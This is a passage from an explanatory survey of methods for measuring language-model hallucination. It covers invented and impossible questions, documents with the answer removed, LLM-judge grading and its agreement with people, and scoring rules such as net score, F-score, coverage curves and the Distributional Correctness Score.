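The main weakness of invented subjects is that a model may decline to answer because a name seems odd. HalluHard, another benchmark, found that models fabricated more when asked about niche facts than about wholly invented ones. A test that contains only invented subjects may therefore make models look more careful than they are.

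### False premises and missing information

Some requests are impossible to meet, however well a model knows the subject. In one prompt, Dasu and colleagues ask for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory, which a theorem rules out. In another, they ask for code that always acquires two locks in the same order, but in which one thread takes A before B and another takes B before A. The right response is to explain why the request is impossible and perhaps offer a close alternative that is possible.

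Test-makers can be most certain of these items because a proof doesn't depend on the date or on a model's training data. But a model that writes code for the impossible count may not have learned the theorem. The request about the locks avoids this problem because the prompt itself contains the contradiction. For a factual premise, such as a question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize, the test-maker can ask separately how many he won. If the model answers "one" but still gives a year for the second, it had the evidence to reject the premise.

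Sometimes the right response to a false premise is to correct it and carry on. For example, when a prompt misspells the name of a real package, Dasu and colleagues accept a response that uses the real package.

If a question leaves out information needed to answer it, the model should instead ask for that information, such as which bridge the user means by "When did the bridge open?" The test-maker has to check that different readings of the question lead to different answers and that there is no single reading most people would assume.

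*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) uses 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that omits a detail needed to tell what it refers to. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the missing detail. The study's first preregistered hypothesis, however, is that the error rate will be at least 15 percentage points higher on incomplete specialist questions than on complete general ones. A gap like that could come from the specialist subjects, the missing detail or both.

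### Real facts that a model may not know

Obscure real facts are closer than invented ones to what people ask about, and benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience rely on hard questions from specialist fields. But a fact that is obscure to one model may be familiar to another. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test that mixed 106 real concepts, from fields such as law and medicine, with 74 invented ones. The researchers could assume that every model was unfamiliar with the invented concepts. For the real ones, they had GPT-4 compare each model's explanation with a reference explanation and rate the model's familiarity from 1 to 9.

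Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) use a more direct method in *HACK*. They ask a model each question six times, taking its most probable answer once and sampling the other five answers at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how often three small models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) matched the reference answer.

| Correct answers out of six | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
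| All six | 65–67% | 31–35% |
| One to five | 3–4% | about 5% |
| None | 29–32% | 60–64% |

Simhi and colleagues attribute a model's errors on a question to ignorance if it never answers correctly. If it answers correctly all six times but fails under a different prompt, they class the failure as an error made despite knowledge. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Depending on the model and prompt, these errors affected about 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions that a model had consistently answered correctly, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions.

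A hallucination test needs to separate wrong answers from a model that lacks the knowledge, which should have abstained, from wrong answers from a model that has the knowledge, which should have given the correct answer. Both kinds of error may lack support. But if a test counts them all as failures to abstain, a model whose answers change with the wording of the question will seem more willing to guess than it is.

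To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This can't add knowledge, so it should mainly help where the knowledge is already present. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors classified as made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those attributed to ignorance. This supports the distinction overall but doesn't confirm the label on every question, because most errors in the first group stayed wrong and a few in the second were corrected.

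Six attempts are too few to show that a model doesn't know a particular fact. If attempts are independent and the model has the same chance *p* of answering correctly on each, it fails all six with probability (1 − *p*)⁶, which is 26% when *p* is 0.2. Six failures rule out only values of *p* above about 0.39 with 95% confidence, while 30 failures would rule out values above about 0.1. Varying the wording would also be sensible, since a model may answer correctly under one phrasing and not another.

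Even 30 failures don't prove that a wrong answer is unsupported, because the model may have learned something false. A learned falsehood is less likely if the wrong answers vary between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday did.

A list of facts that one model doesn't know can't safely be reused for another. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that, of the questions at least one model knew, both knew about 82% in TriviaQA and 64% in Natural Questions. A researcher comparing two models can restrict the test to facts that neither knows, so that both get the same questions and have the same reason to abstain.

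### Documents with the answer removed

A test-maker can also remove the answer from a supplied document while leaving the question unchanged. Deciding whether the remaining text still supports an answer can be difficult. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient with the added information that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

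The definition works well for measuring hallucination because it doesn't require the supported answer to be true. For example, Bang and colleagues' document about an Olympics on Mars would count as sufficient for the question they ask about it.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then tested several ways to automate the labelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text. With only 115 pairs, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%, so anyone using this method on new data should check a sample by hand.

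The effort is worthwhile because existing datasets can be misleading. Joren and colleagues took 500 questions from the "answerable" part of Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Gemini classified 55.4% of them as lacking sufficient context.

A model given an insufficient document may already know the answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. A researcher should therefore also ask each question without any document. The prompt should state whether the model may use its own knowledge, because a model restricted to the document should abstain even when it knows the answer.

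In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and asked three small models each question with different sets of five passages.

- **Full.** All five passages come from the text that supports the answer.
- **Degraded.** Three passages support the answer, and the other two are on a similar topic but don't contain it.
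- **Missing.** All five passages are on a similar topic and none contains the answer.
- **Misleading.** One passage supports a wrong answer that Setiawan has put in place of the right one, and the other four contain no answer. Only 532 of the questions allowed a clean substitution.

When instructed to abstain if the passages lacked the information, the models answered at most 3% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

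Setiawan's main measure counts every answer in the misleading condition as a hallucination. Repeating the planted name isn't a hallucination by the definition used here, because the passage supports it and the models were told to answer only from the passages. The condition is useful for testing whether models accept false documents, but it shouldn't be part of a measure of how readily they answer without evidence.

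The degraded condition barely weakened the evidence. Each question had only one or two passages that supported the answer, so Setiawan repeated them to fill the five slots, and three slots still held supporting passages in the degraded version. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the share of attempted answers that were correct fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. The experiment compares full evidence with none and doesn't show what the models would do with partial evidence.

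### Grading evidence in steps

Questions for which a model has partial evidence matter because they reveal differences in answering threshold. For facts stored in the model, a simple measure of evidence is the share of repeated attempts that are correct. In *HACK*, only 3% to 5% of the questions had between one and five correct answers out of six, so a random sample of 1,000 might include only 30 to 50 of them. More attempts would probably find others among the questions with six right or six wrong answers. A test-maker should still seek out these questions and include more of them than a random sample would.

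Supplied evidence allows finer control, especially if the subject is invented, so that the model can't fill the gaps from memory. Take the question "In which country was the architect of Tedoso Hall born?" A test-maker could write these versions:

| Evidence | What the passages state | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Ana Ruvel designed Tedoso Hall. She was born in Peru. | Peru |
| Suggestive | Ana Ruvel designed Tedoso Hall. She went to primary school in Peru. | Abstain, or offer Peru only as a guess |
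| Partial | Ana Ruvel designed Tedoso Hall. | Abstain, and say that her birthplace is missing |
| Related | Tedoso Hall seats 900 people. | Abstain |
| None | (no passages) | Abstain |

All the versions below "complete" would count as insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. In their similar example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to conclude that Bob was. Using several insufficient versions shows how far a model goes beyond the evidence. One model may stop answering as soon as the birthplace is missing, while another answers from the school and a third names a country with no evidence.

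As far as possible, the steps should differ only in evidence. If the complete version is much longer than the others, for instance, a model may be responding to length. Padding the shorter versions with irrelevant sentences would reduce this risk. The test-maker should also vary the correct country, so that a model that tends to guess Peru doesn't get credit for reading the passages.

### Why every set needs answerable questions

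A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. The test therefore needs answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones. Responses to the answerable questions also provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

Psychologists faced a similar problem when measuring how much people exaggerate their knowledge. In 1972, two researchers asked consumers how familiar they were with items that did not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) improved on this by mixing real items with invented ones. Its 150-item questionnaire covers ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and consumer products, each with 12 real items and 3 invented ones. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

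Mixing real and invented items lets the researchers separate knowledge from bias using signal detection theory. People score high on accuracy if they claim to know many real items and few invented ones, and high on bias if they claim to know many of both. Claims about invented items alone would be a poorer measure of bias, because they often correlate with claims about real items, which partly reflect knowledge. In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated .48 with IQ test scores, and bias correlated .40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. When the students retook the questionnaire eight weeks later, their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at .76 for accuracy and .80 for bias.

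*Vocabulary overclaiming* points out two weaknesses in the technique. The result may depend on how tempting the invented items are, and nobody checks whether people know the real items they claim to know. The second problem is easy to fix with language models, because a researcher can follow each claim with a question about the item.

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 an over-claiming questionnaire in June 2023, hoping to measure hallucination. The model got a perfect score on two consecutive days. Speed concluded that the questionnaire would not detect hallucinations in language models and dropped it from the study.

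That conclusion is reasonable for this questionnaire but too strong for the technique in general. GPT-3.5 might have seen the questionnaire in training, although Speed thought contamination was not a major concern because many of the study's tests are hard to find. A more likely explanation is that the questionnaire asks directly whether an item is familiar, which raises the possibility that it is not. Hallucination tests usually ask a question that assumes the item exists.

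SyntHal shows how large this effect can be. When the system prompt asked for a single short phrase, Qwen2.5-7B gave an invented answer to 87% of the questions and Gemma-7B to 64%. When the prompt told them to answer only if they knew and otherwise to reply "I don't know", both rates fell to zero. A model can therefore score perfectly under one prompt and hallucinate often under another. A prompt under which every model scores perfectly also can't show which hallucinates less.

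Good answerable questions differ as little as possible from the unanswerable ones. Dasu and colleagues slightly edited impossible requests to add 91 that models can satisfy. For example, they replaced an invented package with a real one that does the same job, or dropped one of two incompatible requirements. The 17 models gave 1,547 responses to these requests, and only one was a refusal. The models hallucinated on 54% of the original 270 requests and refused 31%.

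Dasu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise impossible requests. The solvable requests show that the models weren't refusing indiscriminately, but failing to recognise impossible requests is only part of the explanation. In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. That looks more like a criterion set far towards answering. The false-alarm rate, at one refusal in 1,547, is also too close to zero to estimate sensitivity reliably, the same problem that arose for o4-mini.

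Harder answerable questions would help, because a model can tell famous real packages from invented ones by familiarity alone. A better match for an invented package is a little-used real one that the model has been shown to use correctly. Setiawan takes a similar precaution by counting unnecessary abstentions only on questions that the model answered correctly when it had the full evidence and was allowed to abstain.

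### How much the choice of question matters

Dasu and colleagues' benchmark gave the same 17 models every kind of request, and the hallucination figures varied greatly from one kind to another.

| Request involves | Share of responses that hallucinate |
|---|---|
| Invented npm package (JavaScript) | 94% |
| Invented Rust package | 87% |
| Invented C header | 76% |
| Invented Go module | 63% |
| Invented Python module | 63% |
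| Invented Java API | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |
| Classic problem with a changed condition | 5% |

A test with nine npm requests for every Java request would give an overall rate of about 88%, and a test with the proportions reversed would give about 39%. Because the overall rate depends on the mix of questions, it means little unless the mix reflects some real use or the test-maker reports the rate for each kind separately.

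The individual prompt explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and the model explained 15%. Of the 270 prompts, 33 made at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinate, and 10 made none hallucinate. The rest of the variance includes chance and cases where a prompt made some models hallucinate but not others. The study can't separate these because it collected only one response from each model to each prompt.

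The measured difference between small and large models also depends on the choice of questions. On requests that are impossible in theory, the hallucination figure fell from 84% for the smallest models (7 billion parameters or fewer) to 32% for the largest (80 billion or more). On requests for plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

Dasu and colleagues also presented the requests in ten different framings. Hallucinations appeared in 64% of responses when the prompt asked for an example for internal documentation, compared with 44% when it was framed as a quick question and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The gap of about 21 points has a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Each request appeared in only one framing, and each framing had only 21 to 32 requests, so some of the gap may come from differences between the requests. Presenting every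 request in every framing would rule this out.

#### Relations that make guessing easy

SyntHal suggests one reason why some questions draw more invented answers than others. Lu and colleagues propose that it depends on how a model represents the relation between a subject and its answer. A relation is linear if one fixed rule, the same for every subject, roughly converts the model's internal representation of the subject (**s**) into its representation of the answer (**o**):

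**ô** = W**s** + **b**

Here W is a matrix, **b** is a vector and **ô** is the predicted representation of the answer. The researchers estimated W and **b** from real examples, such as musicians and their instruments, and tested the rule on examples they had held back. Their measure of linearity is the average of

cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**),

which shows how much closer the rule brings the subject's representation to the direction of the right answer. Their idea is that a model can apply such a rule to a subject that doesn't exist and still get something plausible. For a relation without such a rule, no answer comes easily, so the model is more likely to abstain.

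Across the 15 relations, linearity correlated with the hallucination rate at .58 for Llama-3.1-8B, .60 for Qwen2.5-7B, .66 for Gemma-7B and .84 for Mistral-7B. It therefore accounts for about a third to 70% of the variance between relations, depending on the model. These estimates are imprecise because there are only 15 relations, and the 95% interval for Gemma runs from .19 to .95.

The correlations don't show that linearity causes the hallucinations, because linear relations may also tend to have few possible answers. A model asked which continent Tedoso Hall is on has only a handful of options to guess from, for example, while a question about someone's father has far more possible answers. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with six sets of statistical controls. The link with linearity remained significant under five, but not when they controlled for the effective number of possible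 answers. Under either explanation, a test that asks which country landmarks are in may make a model look far readier to hallucinate than one that asks about people's fathers.

#### More questions or more repeats

Repeating a question many times shows how a model responds to that question, but it can't make up for having few questions. Suppose a researcher asks *n* questions *k* times each. If σ_b² is the variance between the questions' own hallucination rates and σ_w² is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, the standard error of the overall rate is

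√[(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n]

Increasing *k* reduces only the second term. Suppose the average rate is 50% and the rates for individual questions have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Asking 20 questions 100 times each (2,000 responses) gives a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, while asking 200 questions once each gives about 7 points.

SyntHal's 200 subjects per relation give a precise hallucination rate for each of its 15 relations, but they don't show what the rate would be for other relations. A test-maker who wants to generalise should therefore cover many relations, several package registries and several framings, with fewer questions on each. Questions that all models get right, or all get wrong, don't help to rank models, but removing them would distort the overall rate. Choosing questions because a particular model failed them will make that model look worse than it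 would on a fresh sample.

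## Grading the answers and computing a score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple procedure for grading a model's answers and combining the grades into a score. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favour models from the same family. Each model answers without tools or documents, under instructions to give just the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know,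 because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A grading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each response with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it matched human grading better than three other models did, though they don't give a figure for the agreement. The examples below answer a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

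| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response matches the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | The response is accurate but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference answer | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model declines, or asks for more context | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

### Responses that are hard to grade

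A hedged answer can look like both a guess and an abstention. A model asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment might reply that it doesn't know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues' instructions count this reply as not attempted, even though it includes the reference answer, Ginet. Wei and colleagues' original SimpleQA rules are stricter about extra names. If a model correctly names the footballer who scored in a match and adds that it thinks a teammate scored too but isn't sure, they count the answer as wrong.

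*SimpleQA Verified* requires a model that gives several candidate answers to choose one, and the grader judges only that one. If the model doesn't choose, the response counts as not attempted. This stops models from earning credit by listing names until one is right. But a model that offers three unsupported names without choosing gets the same grade as one that answers "I don't know", so it may be worth recording such lists separately.

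Some responses claim that the requested information doesn't exist. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but a model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number. SimpleQA Verified found this case by grading each response ten times and reviewing the ones whose grades varied most. It then added examples to the grader's instructions so that such replies would consistently count as not attempted. This makes sense in a test of knowledge but is too generous in a test of hallucination, because the reply makes a false claim about the series, possibly without any basis.

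Numerical answers need a tolerance. SimpleQA Verified gives each numerical question its own acceptable range, usually exact for small counts, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. For example, the reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and a response of 2,111,532 now counts as correct. The model had evidently learned the approximate figure, but it may have made up the last digits. A tolerance that gives credit for approximate knowledge can therefore hide this kind of hallucination.

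The line between partially correct and correct can also be arbitrary. In Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. How a tester handles partial answers can substantially change the results. Suppose 100 responses include 40 correct, 10 partially correct, 25 wrong and 25 abstentions. The hallucination rate is 25 out of the 60 responses that weren't correct, or 42%. If the tester counts partial answers as wrong, the rate rises to 35 out of 60, or 58%. If the tester counts them as correct, it rises to 25 out of 50, or 50%, because the denominator is smaller.

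#### Long answers

A long answer may get someone's birthplace right and invent a prize, so a single grade for the whole answer isn't very informative. Graders usually split the answer into separate claims first. Lists are the easiest case. In *ListQA* (2026), a grading model judges each item on a list and then computes two figures:

- precision, the share of the items given that are correct
- recall, the share of the items in the reference list that the answer includes.

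Invented items lower precision. Recall matters too, because a model could get perfect precision by giving one correct item and nothing else. Human labels matched the grading model's on 92.8% of 3,313 items.

To grade prose, someone must first decide what the separate claims are. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checked a grading model on 500 single facts from answers to 250 short questions and 50 long ones. The grader was right about 92% of the facts in short answers and 94% of those in long answers, so grading a claim from a long answer need not be harder. If answers cite sources, as in HalluHard, the grader also has to check whether the sources support the claims.

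The result depends heavily on whether the tester counts claims or answers. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong and each answer makes 20 independent claims, about 64% of the answers contain at least one error. Abstentions are hard to count in prose because a careful model may leave out what it doesn't know. To compute a hallucination rate in the sense used here, the tester needs a list of the facts that a complete answer would include.

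### Checking the grader against people

To check a grading model, people grade a sample of the same responses without seeing the model's grades. Raw agreement can be misleading because two graders who both mark most answers correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

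In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks. Their kappa was 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. The grading model agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of the marks (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). This is clearly below the agreement between the two humans, which is the most a grading model could realistically reach here.

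A grading model can agree with people about as closely as they agree with each other on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently graded 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.95, and Gemini's kappas with them were 0.97 and 0.93. Half of the answers came from Gemini itself and half from GPT-4o. Agreement was similar for both halves, so there was no sign that Gemini favoured its own answers.

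A check like this needs a sample with enough answers of each grade. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses that their grader had marked correct, 100 marked incorrect and 100 marked not attempted, and disagreed with only two grades. But when they had a person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the same grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, and 15 of those were right. Most of the 1,000 answers were right, so even a low error rate on right answers produced a large share of the "incorrect" grades.

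#### Why the direction of the errors matters

Two graders that agree with people equally often can produce very different hallucination rates, depending on the direction of their errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, compares a grading model's judgments of GPT-4o's answers with people's. They agreed on 88.3% of answers. In 10.8% of cases the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. As a result, the grader judged 37.9% of the answers wrong, while people judged 28% wrong.

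Rejecting correct answers inflates the hallucination rate most for a careful, knowledgeable model. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted (10.8 out of 72). Suppose a model answers 90 questions correctly, abstains on 10 and never gives a wrong answer. A grader that rejects 15% of correct answers would report 13.5 wrong answers alongside the 10 abstentions, for a hallucination rate of 57% instead of 0%. If the model instead answered 20 correctly and abstained on 80, the same grader would report a rate of under 4%.

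Graders are often too strict because they see only a short list of reference answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people look up the facts behind 400 answers from an existing dataset. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong. The labels depended on agreement with the reference answers, some of which were incomplete or out of date.

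Their own grader accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. It compiles this note using only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence what it looks up. The table shows the average credit each grader withheld from correct answers and gave to incorrect ones, where full credit is 1.

| Grader | Withheld from correct answers | Given to incorrect answers |
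|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Language model with references only, yes or no | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Feng and colleagues' grader | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The third grader is more balanced but also more lenient towards wrong answers, which a tester who wants to catch as many hallucinations as possible might not accept. Two people grading these answers independently agreed with a kappa of only 0.74, so some of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as correct.

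*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, averages three grades for each response. Averaging reduces random variation between grades but leaves any consistent bias in place, as Feng and colleagues point out. FACTS also lets its grader answer "unknown" for uncertain cases, which made the grader more accurate. But when Feng and colleagues tested earlier graders that could reply "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers given that label were correct. Leaving such answers out would therefore make a model look less accurate than it is.

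### Three scores from the same counts

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct responses, partially correct responses, incorrect responses and abstentions. Jackson and colleagues compute three scores:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The last of these is the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is correct. The table applies the formulas to the calibrated model from earlier, which was given the same 100 questions at three answering thresholds.

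| Threshold | Correct / wrong / abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 / 46 / 0 | 54% | 100% | 8 |
| 0.4 | 51 / 19 / 30 | 51% | 39% | 32 |
| 0.8 | 36 / 4 / 60 | 36% | 6% | 32 |

The version that always answers has the highest accuracy, and the most cautious version has the lowest hallucination rate. The two more cautious versions have the same net score, although one gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. They differ only on the 30 questions where the model's confidence is 0.5. Answering those adds 15 correct and 15 wrong answers, which cancel out.

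### What a wrong answer costs

The tie occurs because the net score deducts one point for a wrong answer. By the relation given earlier, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For a desired threshold *T*, a tester can set the penalty to *L* = *T*/(1 − *T*). The next table shows what the three versions of the model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

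| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Answering pays above | Always answers | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 54 | 51 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 31 | 41.5 | 34 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 75% | −84 | −6 | 24 |
| 9 | 90% | −360 | −120 | 0 |

The top row is plain accuracy, under which guessing is always worthwhile, and the middle row is the net score, which has a threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct half a point for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9 points, under which a model gets a positive score only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are correct. The right penalty depends on the purpose, since someone brainstorming titles for a quiz can tolerate more wrong answers than someone checking a drug dose.

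The prompt should state the penalty for a wrong answer, because the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Jackson and colleagues tell models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but they don't specify how much better. A model could reasonably follow this instruction by abstaining whenever its confidence was below 80%, but it would then lose points on questions where its confidence was between 50% and 80%.

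SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use another summary, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. With *N* questions, of which the model attempts *A*, it simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (*N* + *A*).

If one more attempt has a probability *q* of being right, it adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*q* to the numerator, so it raises the score on average whenever *q* is more than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by answering any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting right, and the threshold never exceeds 50%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score can reward guessing, and recommend a fixed penalty for wrong answers to anyone who wants to avoid this.

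### How each score can mislead

A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Only 3 of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 had a net score above zero, so a model that answered nothing would have ranked fourth. All 36 models attempted at least 42% of the questions, but a tester should still report coverage alongside either score to show how often a model refused to answer.

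A model can also make up for guessing in the net score by knowing more. On 100 questions, a model that never abstains and gets 70 right and 30 wrong scores 40, while a model that gets 30 right and abstains on the other 70 scores 30, even though it never answers incorrectly.

The hallucination rate avoids that problem but has two of its own. One is that lucky guesses count as correct and so drop out of its denominator. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 60 questions and guesses on half of them. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right, it makes 6 correct guesses and 24 wrong ones and abstains on 30, for a rate of 24 out of 54, or 44%. If the questions have only two possible answers and half the guesses are right, the rate falls to 15 out of 45, or 33%, even though the model guessed just as often. In general, if it guesses on a share *g* of the questions it doesn't know and a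 guess is right with probability *r*, the measured rate is *g*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *gr*). When questions have many possible answers, *r* is low and the distortion is small.

The other problem, described earlier, is that a more knowledgeable model can have a higher rate at the same threshold. Comparing models only on questions that neither can answer avoids this.

Changing the questions can have a similar effect on the net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Scores from the original 6,000 questions can't be compared directly with scores from the revised set.

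Results from SimpleQA Verified show how far apart the scores can be. The figures below are percentages of 1,000 questions, and all three models are from 2025.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F-score | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 98% | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | 96% | −41.3 |

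Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best net score and the worst hallucination rate, because it answers far more questions correctly than the others and almost never abstains.

### Plotting error against coverage

A tester can avoid choosing a single penalty by plotting a curve. The tester ranks a model's answers from most to least confident, then calculates the share of wrong answers among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The curve shows this error rate against coverage, the share of answers included. The calibrated model has an error rate of 10% at 40% coverage, 27% at 70% coverage and 46% at full coverage.

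The three thresholds that produced such different scores therefore correspond to three points on one curve. Changing the threshold moves a model along its curve, while more knowledge or better discrimination can lower the curve. A model whose curve is below another's everywhere makes fewer errors at any coverage.

An ordinary benchmark run gives only one point per model, its error rate at a single level of coverage. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 45.9% of its attempts wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% and got 44.1% wrong. Gemini's error rate was slightly lower even though its hallucination rate was almost five times as high. If Gemini's confidence is at all informative, its error rate would be lower still at Claude's level of coverage, but measuring this would require a confidence score for every answer.

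The main drawback of the method is that those scores are hard to get. The tester has to make the model answer every question, including those it would have declined, and the instruction to do so may change its other answers. Many companies don't provide their models' output probabilities. Stated percentages are available for any model, but they are so coarse that the curve has only a few large steps. Repeated sampling gives a finer measure but multiplies the computation needed for the test. The left end of the curve is also based on very few answers. In a test of 400 questions, the error rate at 5% coverage is based on only 20 answers.

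A curve shows what would happen if someone imposed a threshold on the model, so the tester should also mark the point where the model falls without one. If two curves cross, the better model depends on the coverage the user wants.

Grading errors can distort decisions based on confidence. Feng and colleagues compared several rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence and picked the best ones using exact-match grades, which had rejected 42% of the correct answers in their test set. At a threshold of 80%, using the chosen rules instead of the unadjusted confidence meant accepting 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. The strict grades had made the model seem overconfident, and correcting for that made it abstain far too often. With human grades, the chosen rules did worse overall than no adjustment. The difference was much smaller in a second test on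 new questions, where it could have been due to chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Scoring the whole spread of confidence

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses all of the probabilities a model assigns on a multiple-choice question, including the probability of an added "I don't know" option. With the usual settings, his Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

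DCS = (P_correct − P_wrong) × (1 − P_don't know)

where P_wrong is the total probability of all the wrong options. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. Burns also allows different weights for correct and wrong answers, which lead to the same relation between penalty and threshold as before.

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 40%, making it their top choice. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", for a DCS of (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or about −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", for a DCS of (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or about 0.12. Both models would get full marks on accuracy and the net score, but the DCS distinguishes a model whose probability is split among several answers from one whose probability is split mainly between an answer and abstaining.

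Burns tested six small models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 67.8%.

The score needs probabilities for a fixed list of options, so it is hard to apply to questions where the model writes its own answer. It also rewards a model for refusing every question. A model that always put its full probability on "I don't know" would score 0 and beat all six of Burns' models, whose averages ranged from −0.22 to −0.08.

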